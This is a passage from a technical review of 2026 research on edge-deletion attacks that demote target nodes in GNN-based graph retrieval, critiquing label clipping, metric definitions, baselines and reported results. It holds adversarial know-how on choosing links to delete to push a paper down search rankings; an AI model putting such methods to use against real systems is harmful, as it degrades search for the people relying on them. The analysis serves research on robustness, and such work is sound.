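Clipping the labels also biases the scorer towards links whose deletion has unpredictable effects. A model that minimises squared error learns the average label of links with the same features. For example, deleting a link from one such group might always lower similarity by 0.05, while deleting a link from another lowers it by 0.2 half the time and raises it by 0.2 the other half. Deletions from the second group have no effect on average, but their clipped labels are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1, so the scorer ranks the second group above the first.

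With unclipped labels, the averages would be 0.05 and 0, and the scorer would choose correctly. It could also predict negative values, so the attacker would know when to stop. Clipping suits a scorer whose output can't be negative, and Hosseini and colleagues give no other reason for it.

The bias should be worst when the features poorly predict the direction of the change. They report that deletions sometimes raised the target's rank, so labels of both signs occur in their graphs.

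### The price of a label

Each label requires measuring the target's similarity or rank with and without the link. If the encoder is fixed, the attacker only has to rerun it on the altered graph. Each target needs few trials on the graphs in the two papers. The table gives the number of trials per target as the average number of links per node, rounded, and leaves out the one measurement on the intact graph.

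| Graph | Each link once | Greedy with retesting, up to five deletions | Every set of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Cora, PubMed | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| CoraFull | 6 | 20 | 62 |
| Amazon-Photo | 31 | 145 | 206,367 |

Many nodes have far more links than average, and for those the last column grows very quickly. The first column grows only in proportion to the number of links.

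Testing every link in a graph is also feasible. Amazon-Photo has the most links of the five graphs, about 119,000 if the published count includes both directions. Deleting each link separately and re-encoding the graph each time would show how the deletion affects both endpoints. Hosseini and colleagues allowed their baselines four days to generate attacks for the chosen targets. All 119,000 trials would fit into four days if each took less than 2.9 seconds. A two-layer GCN normally encodes a graph the size of Amazon-Photo (7,650 nodes) in a small fraction of a second on a modern graphics card.

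Labelling takes a lot of computation in a poisoning attack, because each trial deletion requires a new round of training. In their example, Hamidi Rad and colleagues train a GCN for ten epochs (passes over the training data). The ROKSANA documentation lists a default of 200 epochs for a graph attention network, an encoder that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Labelling each link of 1,000 average targets in Amazon-Photo separately would take about 31,000 rounds of training, or 6.2 million epochs at 200 per round.

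The labels would also be noisy, because retraining changes ranks even without a deletion. Suppose the target's rank varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 places, and the deletion lowers it by five places on average. The attacker would need 128 independent runs with the link and 128 without it to reduce the standard error of the measured difference to half the true effect. Starting each pair of runs from the same random seed should reduce the noise, but small differences can still grow during training.

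Both papers present their attacks as needing no retraining, which suggests that the labels come from a fixed encoder. An attacker could still use those labels for poisoning by choosing links with the old encoder and letting the system retrain after they are removed. Whether this works depends on how much retraining changes the order of the links. Researchers could check by retraining for a small sample of links and comparing the two orders, but neither paper reports doing this.

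### The missing comparison with direct search

An attacker who can run trials on a target can measure the effect of deleting each link directly, so even a model that reproduced its labels perfectly would add no information. If the attacker can delete only one of the target's own links, the best choice is the one with the largest measured rank change, provided the trials use the same fixed encoder and query as the final measurement.

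Neither manuscript compares its model with this direct search, or with a greedy search that measures again after each deletion. The comparison would need no new software, since the programs that produce the training labels already carry out the trial deletions. Without the direct-search result, readers can't tell how close the model comes to the largest demotion possible from one deletion. If direct search demoted targets by 40 places on average and the model by 36, the model would have achieved 90% of that maximum.

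The papers' baselines make the models look better than they might otherwise. The random, degree and PageRank rules choose edges without measuring the effect of any deletion, while the trained models learn from many measured deletions. VIKING and Nettack use more information about the encoder but were designed for other tasks. A model could therefore win these comparisons because it had trial results on the right task, even if the learning added nothing. *EvA*, an evolutionary search from the same year, also uses measured outcomes and would have been a fairer baseline, but neither paper includes it.

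At larger budgets, greedy search has an advantage over both models. Both methods choose the set of links with the largest sum of separate scores, which assumes that a deletion does the same damage whatever else the attacker deletes. The three-neighbour example violates that assumption, since deleting $b$ helps the target at first but harms it once $a$ is gone. Hosseini and colleagues nevertheless claim that their scoring "ensures that deletions act synergistically". Their evidence is that damage grows with the budget, which can happen without any interaction between the deletions. To test for synergy, they would have to compare the damage from deleting several links together with the sum of the damage from deleting each alone.

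Either model could take account of earlier deletions if the attacker re-encoded the target, recomputed the features and scored the remaining links again before choosing each new link. Five deletions would take four extra encodings, compared with up to 145 for greedy search on an average target in Amazon-Photo. The training data would need to include graphs with some links already missing, so that the model could learn how the effects change.

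### When training can save trials

A trained model saves trials only if it predicts well for targets it wasn't trained on. If an attacker tests the links of 500 targets by trial deletion to train the model, the attacker already has measurements for those targets and doesn't need predictions. Testing another 500 targets with similar numbers of links would take about as many trials as the training did, so the model saves trials overall only if the attacker uses it on more than 500 new targets. Its choices will usually be somewhat worse than those based on measurements.

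Neither manuscript states whether training excluded the targets later attacked. Khosrojerdi and colleagues refer to a set of training edges without explaining how they chose it. Hosseini and colleagues pool the examples from all training targets but report the computation needed for training *per target*, so it is unclear whether they trained one scorer for the whole graph or repeated the training around each target. A proper test would set aside whole targets with all their links, because if the links were split at random, a link between two targets could appear in training for one and in testing for the other. The two examples would have nearly identical features if AGG treats both endpoints alike.

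Khosrojerdi and colleagues also claim that their estimator can generalise to unseen graphs, but its features make that unlikely. Swapping the first two numbers in every embedding, including the query's, leaves all cosine similarities and ranks unchanged, but an estimator trained on the original order would receive different inputs and could give different scores. Two encoders trained separately may differ by this kind of rearrangement even on the same graph, and encoders for different graphs have even less in common.

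Features that keep their values when the embedding coordinates are swapped would have a better chance. These include the cosine between the target and its neighbour, the cosine of each with the query, the lengths of the embeddings and the two degrees. For an additive encoder, the effect of a small loss depends on exactly these cosine similarities. A model that used these features could learn when a neighbour strengthens or weakens the target's match with the query.

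Transfer between encoders matters most for attackers who can't run trials on the target system. They could train a model on a private graph with their own encoder, then apply it to the target. The edge impact estimator would still need embeddings from the target system, which search services rarely publish. The ego-network scorer might not need them if its features came only from the links and the public text, but the manuscript doesn't specify those features.

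## Computing average rank demotion and attack success rate

Average rank demotion (ARD) and attack success rate (ASR) start from the same measurement, the target's rank before and after the deletions. The experimenter makes several choices on the way from that measurement to a published number, and most of them can change the number even though the attack stays the same. In order, the steps are:

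1. Choose the targets $T$, the queries $Q_t$ for each target and the candidate set $C$.
2. Embed the intact graph and record each target's rank $r(t,q)$ for each of its queries.
3. Delete up to $B$ edges for one target.
4. Embed the altered graph, retraining the encoder first if the attack is poisoning.
5. Rank the same candidates for the same queries and record the new rank $r'(t,q)$.
6. Restore the edges and repeat from step 3 for the next target.
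7. Combine the rank changes into ARD and ASR.

Without step 6, the ranks of later targets would also reflect the deletions made for earlier ones.

The significance of a one-place drop depends on the candidate set. If only a random tenth of PubMed's papers are candidates, a fall of 50 places in the full ranking appears as a fall of about five. Some benchmarks sample a much smaller fraction. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) mentions one for predicting missing facts in a knowledge graph, which ranks each answer among 1,001 candidates although the graph has about 80 million entities. If the candidates are a random sample, one place there represents about 80,000 places in the full ranking.

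### Averages and thresholds

With $\Delta r(t,q)=r'(t,q)-r(t,q)$, the average over targets and queries is

$$\mathrm{ARD}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\overline{\Delta r}(t),\qquad \overline{\Delta r}(t)=\frac{1}{|Q_t|}\sum_{q\in Q_t}\Delta r(t,q).$$

This gives every target the same weight. Averaging over all target-query pairs at once would give more weight to targets with many queries.

ASR also needs a threshold $m$, the smallest demotion that counts as a success:

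$$\mathrm{ASR}_m=\frac{\bigl|\{t\in T:\overline{\Delta r}(t)\ge m\}\bigr|}{|T|}.$$

With one query per target, $m=1$ counts any drop in rank as a success. When each target has several queries, the average can mislead. A target that falls 12 places for one query and rises four places for each of two others has an average demotion of 1.3, so it counts as a success at $m=1$ although it rose in most searches. Counting each target-query pair separately would give one success in three.

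A third criterion counts only targets that leave the first $k$ results. For a single query, the exit rate is

$$\mathrm{Exit}_k=\frac{\bigl|\{t\in T:r(t)\le k<r'(t)\}\bigr|}{\bigl|\{t\in T:r(t)\le k\}\bigr|}.$$

The denominator of the attack success rate includes only targets that started in the top $k$, since the others can't drop out of the top $k$. Only about one PubMed paper in 2,000 is in the top ten for a given query, so the experimenter has to choose targets from the search results.

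The table applies the three criteria to four possible moves. The last column gives the loss in reciprocal rank, $1/r-1/r'$.

| Move | Rank demotion | Any drop | At least 5 places | Left the top 10 | Loss in reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 13 | 10 | yes | yes | yes | 0.256 |
| 3000 to 3010 | 10 | yes | yes | was never in it | 0.000001 |
| 10 to 11 | 1 | yes | no | yes | 0.009 |
| 1 to 9 | 8 | yes | yes | no | 0.889 |

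The first two moves add the same amount to ARD, but only the first one takes a paper off the page that most searchers read. Measured by reciprocal rank, the first loss is more than 230,000 times as large as the second. But reciprocal rank depends heavily on the very top places. A fall from first to second lowers it by 0.5, almost twice as much as a fall from third to thirteenth. The exit rate treats every place in the top ten alike, so a fall from first to ninth doesn't change it.

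*Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* describes its ASR as the percentage of targets that an attack "successfully demoted". It gives no threshold, which suggests that any drop counts. It also doesn't state the budget for those percentages. Hosseini and colleagues report only ARD, which their manuscript describes as measuring how much the target's rank degrades. The manuscript's next sentence breaks off after one word. Neither paper explains how it combines results from several queries for one target.

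### Three attacks with the same average

Suppose three attacks each have ten targets and an ARD of 5.

| What happens to the ten targets | ARD | ASR, any drop | ASR, at least 10 places | ARD if rises count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One falls 50 places, nine stay | 5 | 10% | 10% | 5 |
| All fall 5 places | 5 | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Five fall 20 places, five rise 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 10 |

The first attack demotes one paper sharply and leaves the ranks of the others unchanged. The second demotes every target slightly, and the third raises the rank of half of its targets. Which attack looks best depends on the threshold, since the second has the highest success rate when any drop counts and the lowest when only drops of ten places or more count.

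The first and third attacks have the same standard deviation, 15 places, so reporting it would not distinguish them. The standard error of the average is also the same for both, at 5 places, which is as large as the average itself. Ten targets would be far too few to tell either attack from one that does nothing.

ARD and the any-drop ASR are more useful together. If a share $p_\downarrow$ of targets fall by $f$ places on average and a share $p_\uparrow$ rise by $g$ places on average, then

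$$\mathrm{ARD}=p_\downarrow f-p_\uparrow g.$$

Dividing ARD by the any-drop ASR, $p_\downarrow$, therefore gives the average fall among the demoted targets if no target rose, and a lower bound on that average if some did. For the third attack, the division gives 10 places, but the demoted targets fell 20 on average.

Counting rises in rank as zero doubles the third attack's ARD. That would be fair for an attacker who checks each result and restores the links if the target has risen, but neither 2026 method includes such a check. Hosseini and colleagues clip rises to zero in their training labels but not in their results, which include negative averages. A study could also report the average fall among only the demoted targets, which would be 50, 5 and 20 in these examples, if it also reported the share of targets that were demoted.

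A help-hurt diagram shows the individual changes that an average combines. It usually has one bar for each query or target, sorted by size, with improvements on one side of zero and losses on the other. The first attack would appear as one tall bar, the second as ten short ones, and the third as five tall bars on one side and five half as tall on the other. Readers can work out ASR for any threshold by counting the bars that reach it.

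Khosrojerdi and colleagues use such a diagram to compare their edge impact estimator with the three strongest baselines. They report that the estimator affected a larger share of targets and demoted them further. Their caption refers to "helped and hurt queries", while the text discusses target nodes. These labels can be confusing because a hurt target is a success for the attacker.

### Ties, moving queries and retraining

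Two papers with the same features and neighbours have identical GCN embeddings, so they tie for every query. The rank formula used so far counts only candidates with a strictly higher score, which places the target first among tied candidates. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, call this the optimistic rank. They reviewed the code behind many papers on knowledge graphs and found three other rules in use. The pessimistic rank places the target last among tied candidates, the realistic rank is the average of the optimistic and pessimistic ranks, and the non-deterministic rank is whatever position the sorting program produces.

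The rule for ranking ties can decide whether an attack counts as a success. Suppose three candidates score above the target and 20 others tie with it, so the target ranks between 4th and 24th depending on the rule. Deleting an edge then lowers the target's score slightly, so all 20 move ahead of it and it ranks 24th under every rule.

| Rule for ties | Rank before | Rank after | Rank demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
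| Optimistic | 4 | 24 | 20 |
| Realistic | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| Pessimistic | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the realistic rank, which is reproducible. If an encoder gives every candidate the same score, the realistic rank places the target in the middle of the list, where random scores would put it on average. Under the optimistic rule, the same encoder would rank every target first.

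When the query is a node, the experimenter must also decide whether to recompute its vector after the deletion. Suppose a target with features $(1,1)$ and a query node with features $(1,0)$ are linked only to each other. With the additive encoder from the earlier examples, both have the embedding $(2,1)$, so their similarity is 1. Deleting their link lowers the similarity to 0.71 if the experimenter recomputes the query vector, but only to 0.95 with the old one. Recomputing gives the rank that a searcher would see after the attack, while keeping the old vector helps measure how much of the change comes from the target's own embedding.

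Retraining adds random changes to every rank. For one query, the rank changes of all the candidates sum to zero, because each place one candidate loses is gained by another. Retraining without removing any edges therefore gives randomly chosen targets an ARD of about zero, but their any-drop ASR would be close to 50% if rises and falls are about equally common.

A higher threshold removes most of these false successes. If a target's rank varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 places, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 28. If the differences are normally distributed, a threshold of 47 places would count about 5% of untouched targets as successes.

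Targets chosen from the top of the results need a separate control because they tend to fall when the model is retrained, even without an attack. A paper ranked first in one training run can only stay there or fall in the next. The control must use training runs on the intact graph other than the one used to choose the targets, since their ranks in that run are high partly by luck.

### What ROKSANA computes

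The ROKSANA toolkit compares a search method before and after an attack using Hit@$k$, Recall@$k$ and a demotion value. In its source code, Hit@$k$ is 1 if at least one correct node appears in the first $k$ results and 0 otherwise, while Recall@$k$ is the share of all correct nodes that appear there. According to its documentation, the demotion value is how far the target falls in rank. The toolkit saves these values for each query, so a user can compute ARD and ASR with any threshold from its output.

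The correct nodes for a query are the query node itself and any others with exactly the same features. If no other node shares those features, Hit@$k$ drops from 1 to 0 exactly when the target leaves the top $k$. Otherwise, Hit@$k$ can stay at 1 even after the target leaves. In the sample record on the package's page, Hit@5 falls from 1 to 0 and Recall@5 falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The 0.3 can't be right, because recall above zero requires at least one hit.

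Hamidi Rad and colleagues explain on that page that the target is typically the query node itself. The demotion value then measures how far a paper falls in a search for its own words. If the system uses a fixed GCN to encode those words as a paper without links, deleting all of the target's links makes its embedding identical to the query's, so it ranks first, apart from ties. The protein paper from the first example has a similarity of 0.98 to its own words with all its links, 0.97 after the attacker deletes the two biology links, and 1 after the attacker deletes all three. An attack that always uses its full budget of five deletions would send most papers in Cora to the top of such a search.

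The printed example in the toolkit's paper also departs from the seven steps. Hamidi Rad and colleagues attack every query node in turn, then train one new GCN. With a tenth of Cora's papers as queries and two changes for each, the data contains about 540 changes when training starts. Each demotion value therefore reflects the changes meant for that target, all the other changes, and the random variation of a single training run.

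Not all of the package's attacks delete edges. Its page describes the random attack as adding or removing edges, and the VIKING attack, which the printed example uses, as changing the query node's features. Their demotion values therefore don't measure the damage from deletions alone. The example for submitting results to the public leaderboard uploads the first query's Hit@$k$ from *before* the attack, so the submitted score doesn't measure the attack's effect.

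### Measures from other fields

In node classification, an attack succeeds when it pushes the target across a class boundary, but a ranking has no such built-in threshold. Bojchevski and Günnemann grouped their classification results by degree and found that nodes with few links were easier to misclassify, while the baseline attacks failed on every high-degree node. Grouping ARD by degree would show whether most of the demotion comes from targets with few links.

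In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure how much an attack changes the probability of the correct class. They study added links and keep the model fixed. The closest equivalent for search is the change in the target's similarity to the query. This similarity can fall while the target's rank stays the same, but another deletion or a new competing node could then lower the rank.

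Research on text search uses measures much closer to ARD and ASR, although it mostly studies attackers who want to promote a document. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey from November 2025, list the share of documents an attack promotes, the average number of places gained and the share that enter the top $K$. Reversing the direction turns these into ASR, ARD and a version of the exit rate. A fourth measure, the normalised ranking shift, divides the places gained by the original rank. For demotion it becomes

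$$\frac{r'-r}{r}\times100\%,$$

which is 333% for a fall from 3 to 13 and 0.33% for one from 3000 to 3010.

Because this measure divides by the original rank, a demotion can far exceed 100%, while a promotion cannot exceed it at all. A fall from 1st to 101st is 10,000%, so one such target could dominate an average over hundreds of targets. Dividing by the new rank instead keeps every fall below 100% and gives 77% and 0.33% for the two earlier examples.

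Liu and colleagues also list ways to measure how noticeable an attack is, such as spam detectors, grammar checkers and human judges. For deletion, a simple equivalent would be the share of the target's links that the attacker removed. Losing three links out of four is much easier to spot than losing three out of 31.

Researchers on knowledge graphs have worked on making ranks comparable between lists of different lengths. Berrendorf and colleagues showed that the mean rank and Hits@1, the share of correct answers ranked first, both improve when the candidate set shrinks, even with exactly the same model. Their adjusted mean rank index corrects the mean rank $\mathrm{MR}$ for chance:

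$$\mathrm{AMRI}=1-\frac{\mathrm{MR}-1}{\mathbb E[\mathrm{MR}-1]}.$$

The expectation assumes that every rank is equally likely. The index is 1 if every correct answer ranks first, 0 on average for random scores, and negative for rankings worse than random. With $N$ candidates for every query, an attack lowers the index by $2\,\mathrm{ARD}/(N-1)$. An ARD of 5 lowers it by 0.0037 if all of Cora's papers are candidates and by 0.0005 for PubMed. The adjustment measures the damage relative to the length of the list. Within one list it only rescales ARD, so a fall from 3 to 13 counts the same as one from 3000 to 3010.

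Hoyt and colleagues apply the same correction to mean reciprocal rank and Hits@$k$. They tested four models on four knowledge graphs with between 14 and about 40,000 entities. One model, TuckER, had a higher mean reciprocal rank on the smallest graph, Nations, than on the much larger WN18-RR, but after the correction its score was lower on Nations.

They also propose the geometric mean rank as a compromise between the mean rank, which depends mostly on the worst-placed answers, and reciprocal rank, which depends mostly on the best-placed. If one target falls from 3 to 13 and another from 3000 to 3010, the mean rank grows by less than 1%, from 1,501.5 to 1,511.5. The geometric mean grows from 95 to 198, reflecting the first target's more serious fall while still taking the second into account.

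For a deletion attack, random ranks are the wrong point of comparison, because an attacker who does nothing leaves the ranks as they were. A better zero would be random deletion with the same budget, and a better maximum would be the best set of deletions that a direct search can find:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ARD}_{\text{method}}-\mathrm{ARD}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{ARD}_{\text{best}}-\mathrm{ARD}_{\text{random}}}.$$

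In the three-neighbour example with a budget of one, random deletion has an ARD of −0.33 and the best deletion has an ARD of 2. The index is therefore 1 for deleting $a$, 0.14 for deleting nothing, and −0.71 for deleting $c$. Readers can't compute this index for either 2026 paper without direct-search results.

Hoyt and colleagues' other adjustment is a z-score, the distance from the chance result in standard deviations. An experimenter could repeat random deletion many times and divide a method's lead over random deletion by the standard deviation of the averages from those runs. This would show whether the lead could be luck, but it would not measure damage, because testing four times as many targets would roughly double the z-score of an equally harmful attack.

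## What the published experiments found

In both 2026 studies, the trained model demoted targets further than every baseline did at every budget. Where averages are reported, it beat the best baseline by 1 to 57 places. Neither study reports the number of targets or a standard error, so readers can't tell whether the smaller leads are due to chance.

### The edge impact estimator on three citation graphs

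Khosrojerdi and colleagues tested their edge impact estimator on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, using GCN and GraphSAGE encoders and budgets of one to five edges. They compared it with random deletion, the degree and PageRank rules, and VIKING. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Method | GCN, Cora | GCN, CiteSeer | GCN, PubMed | GraphSAGE, Cora | GraphSAGE, CiteSeer | GraphSAGE, PubMed |
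|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 38 | 61 | 67 | 36 | 57 | 70 |
| PageRank | 38 | 58 | 71 | 36 | 52 | 73 |
| VIKING | 29 | 47 | 61 | 29 | 43 | 65 |
| Edge impact estimator | 60 | 81 | 79 | 53 | 85 | 81 |

These rates have no stated edge budget. They also have no random-deletion baseline to show how many targets would drop in rank if the edges were chosen at random.

The estimator beats the best baseline by 17 to 28 points on Cora and CiteSeer but by only 8 on PubMed. If the two PubMed results are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference would be about six points with 100 targets, so the lead could easily be chance. With 1,000 targets, the standard error would be about two points and the lead would be convincing.

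The average rank demotion appears only in a plot, so the ranges below are approximate readings from its vertical-axis labels. Each range covers all five methods and all five budgets.

| Encoder | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 4 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 30 to 50 |
| GraphSAGE | 3 to 4.5 | 2 to 5 | 30 to 60 |

Khosrojerdi and colleagues report that the estimator always had the highest ARD, so its results at five deletions should lie near the top of each range. On Cora, its lead over random deletion was small. The GCN axis has labels at 4, 4.5 and 5 but none at 3.5 or 5.5. If the plot shows every line in full, random deletion demoted targets by more than 3.5 places, and the estimator added less than two places to that.

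### The ego-network scorer on three larger graphs

Hosseini and colleagues used PubMed, the Amazon-Photo product graph and CoraFull, a larger version of Cora with 19,793 papers. They trained one encoder with EPAGCL and another with GCA, and added three baselines: link prediction, Nettack and NAG-R. The table gives ARD.

| Graph and training method | B | Ego-network scorer | Random deletion | Best baseline |
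|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, EPAGCL | 1 | 23.32 | 2.80 | 14.63 (degree) |
| | 5 | 76.83 | 13.69 | 27.58 (degree) |
| PubMed, GCA | 1 | 37.78 | −2.60 | 10.61 (degree) |
| | 5 | 81.12 | −14.39 | 24.95 (degree) |
| Amazon-Photo, EPAGCL | 1 | 5.73 | 0.60 | 3.77 (degree) |
| | 5 | 15.34 | 0.74 | 8.82 (degree) |
| Amazon-Photo, GCA | 1 | 5.18 | 0.18 | 2.23 (PageRank) |
| | 5 | 12.77 | 0.88 | 7.46 (degree) |
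| CoraFull, EPAGCL | 1 | 5.88 | 0.80 | 4.89 (degree) |
| | 5 | 17.02 | 3.06 | 10.88 (degree) |
| CoraFull, GCA | 1 | 11.42 | 1.36 | 3.74 (Nettack) |
| | 5 | 28.26 | 4.26 | 17.97 (Nettack) |

The results on PubMed are impressive. But on CoraFull with EPAGCL, a single well-chosen deletion pushes the node only 0.99 of a place further down a list of almost 20,000 than the degree rule does, a difference no searcher would notice.

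Hosseini and colleagues write that their method's lead over the others grows with the budget. In rank places, the scorer's lead over the best baseline is larger at five deletions than at one in all six settings, but in four of them it shrinks from the fourth deletion to the fifth. As a ratio, the lead grows on all three graphs with EPAGCL and shrinks on all three with GCA. On CoraFull with GCA, the scorer does 3.1 times as much damage as the best baseline at $B=1$ and 1.6 times as much at $B=5$.

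The size of the gap on PubMed is also a little puzzling. With GCA, the scorer's ARD at five deletions is 95.5 places higher than random deletion's. The average PubMed paper has 4.5 links, so at most three quarters of the papers can have six or more. On papers with five or fewer, all methods that use the full budget of five get the same result if the encoder is fixed. If the targets were chosen at random, the whole difference would therefore have to come from papers with six or more links, and it would average at least 127 places on those papers.

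That is possible in a list of 19,717. But the difference would be easier to explain if the targets had more links than average, the scorer left part of its budget unused, or the experimenters retrained the encoder. The manuscript doesn't report the targets' degrees or the number of links each method deleted. The same question applies to the ECIR study's claim that its estimator's advantage grows with the budget, especially on CiteSeer, where more than half of the papers have five links or fewer.

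### Two baselines that gain only on odd budgets

On PubMed with EPAGCL, the degree rule demotes targets by 24.33 places with three deletions and by 22.75 with four. This small reversal is part of a regular pattern, although on its own it could be harmless, since an extra deletion can help the target. The next table gives the average change in ARD from each extra deletion, over the six combinations of graph and training method.

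| Method | Second deletion | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | +1.5 | +4.3 | −0.2 | +3.5 |
| PageRank | +0.9 | +3.6 | −0.5 | +2.8 |
| Ego-network scorer | +8.4 | +6.4 | +5.0 | +3.8 |

The scorer gains less from each successive deletion, as expected of a method that deletes the most promising link first. The two rules gain from the third and fifth deletions but almost nothing from the second and fourth. For both rules, the fifth deletion adds more than the fourth in all six settings, and the third adds more than the second in 11 of 12 cases. Using different targets at each budget could explain this only if the scorer was tested on a different set from the rules.

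One possible cause is that each undirected link is stored twice, once in each direction. The program for these rules may count each stored entry as one deletion and remove the entry that carries messages into the target before the reversed copy. If so, the second and fourth deletions would barely change the target's embedding, and a budget of five would remove only three links. This is a guess from the numbers, and confirming it would require reading the experiment's code.

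If the guess is right, the fair comparison is between the rules at $B=5$ and the scorer at $B=3$. The scorer still does better in all six settings. With EPAGCL, its result on PubMed is 53.18, against 27.58 for the degree rule, but on CoraFull the gap is much smaller, at 12.25 against 10.88.

The same rows contain a second oddity. The degree rule, as Hosseini and colleagues describe it, starts with low-degree neighbours, so it and the PageRank rule tend to make opposite choices. For a target with two links, the average effect of opposite choices equals the expected effect of random deletion. Yet both rules beat random deletion at every budget in every setting, often by similar amounts (14.63 and 13.51 on PubMed with EPAGCL at $B=1$, against 2.80 for random deletion).

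ROKSANA's degree attack does the reverse and deletes links to the highest-degree neighbours. If the experiments used that version, the two rules would often pick the same links, and similar scores would be expected. The rule that beat random deletion would then be the opposite of the one the manuscript describes. The ECIR manuscript doesn't specify whether its degree rule targets high- or low-degree neighbours, and its success rates for the two rules are identical on Cora. Neither manuscript states whether its baselines came from the toolkit.

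### Attacks that promoted the target

Of the 195 baseline averages that Hosseini and colleagues print, 33 are negative, and 20 of those come from PubMed with GCA.

| Method | B=1 | B=2 | B=3 | B=4 | B=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −2.60 | −8.11 | −9.59 | −12.71 | −14.39 |
| VIKING | −2.83 | −5.88 | −10.21 | −13.77 | −13.00 |
| Link prediction | −2.61 | −19.06 | −26.09 | −34.23 | −39.85 |
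| Nettack | −6.03 | −12.87 | −21.43 | −28.69 | −30.06 |

All four results were worse for the attacker than deleting nothing. The first entry is the most informative because the expected result of one random deletion is the average effect of removing one of the targets' links. In this setting a typical link lowered its target's rank, yet the scorer found single links whose removal demoted targets by an average of 37.78 places. The links around a target must therefore differ greatly in how they affect its rank.

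Hosseini and colleagues suggest that some edges carry noisy messages, that removing them makes the embedding more coherent, and that sparse graphs suffer more from this noise. The idea of noisy edges is plausible, but sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because with EPAGCL on the same PubMed graph, five random deletions demoted targets by 13.69 places.

Link prediction's result of −39.85 would be unsurprising if the queries were about the target's own subject, because unlikely links tend to lead to other subjects. The same explanation fits its results on Amazon-Photo with EPAGCL, which fall from −1.21 to −5.66 as the budget grows. But link prediction demoted targets on CoraFull with both training methods, and explaining the difference would require knowing the queries.

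### Did white-box attacks lose to a black-box one?

Hosseini and colleagues emphasize that their black-box method beat VIKING, which has full access to the model, and Nettack, which has partial access. They attribute VIKING's poor results to global modelling that misses local detail, and Nettack's to a linear stand-in model that can't capture a modern encoder. The experiment doesn't test either explanation, because neither attack was aimed at demoting a node.

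VIKING's ARD stays within 2.4 places of random deletion's at every budget in every setting, including PubMed, where both move from about −14 to about 15. An attack that chose links for reasons unrelated to the query would produce similar results, whereas one that was merely poor at choosing harmful links would probably differ from random deletion at some budget or in some setting. Gupta and Chakraborty tested VIKING on tasks that involve no query.

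It is also unclear which implementation of VIKING the two studies ran. ROKSANA includes an attack called VIKING, described in its source code as removing edges around selected nodes. A reimplementation may not behave like the original.

Nettack is still a strong attack on node classification, the task it was designed for. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-tested widely used attacks on that task under one protocol, with more than 453,000 experiments. With a budget of one change and a GCN retrained afterwards, Nettack caused 33.5% of targets in Cora and 36.4% in CiteSeer to be misclassified, the highest rates in the comparison by small margins. Its result of −30.06 on PubMed is therefore most likely due to its being designed for a different problem. However, it was the best baseline on CoraFull with GCA at all five budgets, which is hard to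 reconcile with the idea that linear surrogate models don't work.

A proper test of whether access helps would keep Nettack's linear model but replace its classification objective with the target's similarity to the query. If that version still performed worse than the ego-network scorer, the result would give some support to the argument about linear approximations.

Nettack can add edges as well as delete them. NAG-R, as Hosseini and colleagues describe it, rewires the graph while preserving each node's degree, which is impossible by deletion alone. The manuscript states that every baseline gets the same budget and evaluation protocol, but it doesn't explain how these methods were turned into deletion attacks. The baselines therefore either lost despite having the extra option of adding edges, or were tested in restricted versions that their designers never proposed.

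NAG-R exceeded the four-day limit on PubMed with EPAGCL and on CoraFull with both training methods, so it has no score in those three settings. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to a running time that grows with the square of the number of nodes. That explains why the attack is slow, but not why only some runs finished. NAG-R completed PubMed with GCA, and CoraFull has only 76 more nodes, which would add less than 1% to the running time. Either the successful run came very close to the limit or something else slowed the others, perhaps CoraFull's 8,710 features per node, compared with PubMed's 500. On PubMed with GCA, NAG-R reached 23.02 places at five deletions and was the best baseline at four.

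### A simple baseline that neither study tried

Ngo and colleagues observe that researchers often test new attacks under more favourable conditions than those used for the baselines. They give several remedies, two of which would have helped here. They averaged over five random splits of the data and three runs per split, and reported the spread. They also chose 50 targets per experiment to cover different kinds of node, including the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest.

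The experiments also included a deliberately naive attack, which picks nodes by degree and features and uses no gradients. Its rate against an ordinary GCN on Cora was 15.5% in the poisoning test, a little under half of Nettack's. Against GNNGuard, a network with a built-in defence, its rate was 6.9%, close to Nettack's 7.5%.

The ranking studies have naive baselines too, but the random, degree and PageRank rules all ignore the query. An obvious alternative is to delete the links to the neighbours with the highest cosine similarity to the query. This needs no trial deletions or training. The attacker in *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* already sees the embeddings, so it would need only the query vector as well. In the example with neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$, this rule deletes $a$ and then $b$, the best possible pair.

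The rule would make mistakes because it ignores the target's other links and the neighbours' weights. But until someone tests it, nobody knows how much of the trained models' lead comes from learning about edges and how much from just having any information about what the searcher wants.

### No independent replication

As of October 2026, there is no known independent replication of either study and no known later study that reports rank demotion for either method. The closest thing to a cross-check is comparing their results on PubMed, the only graph both studies used. Both appear to have trained an encoder on it with the method of Xu and colleagues.

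The two studies appear to disagree on how far random deletion demotes targets. In the ECIR plot for PubMed, the labels are ten places apart and the lowest is 30 for both encoders. If the plot shows every line in full, random deletion demoted targets by more than 20 places at every budget. In the other study, with EPAGCL, it demoted them by between 2.80 and 13.69 places. Different targets, queries or encoder settings could explain the gap, but neither manuscript gives enough detail to tell which did.

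Both manuscripts link to their code. The ROKSANA toolkit includes the ECIR study's three citation graphs, both of its encoders, and attacks with the same names as its four baselines. Rerunning the ECIR experiment in ROKSANA would still not be entirely straightforward, because the toolkit's built-in encoders train on the papers' subject labels, whereas the ECIR study trained its encoders without labels.

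## Why scores differ across datasets and encoders

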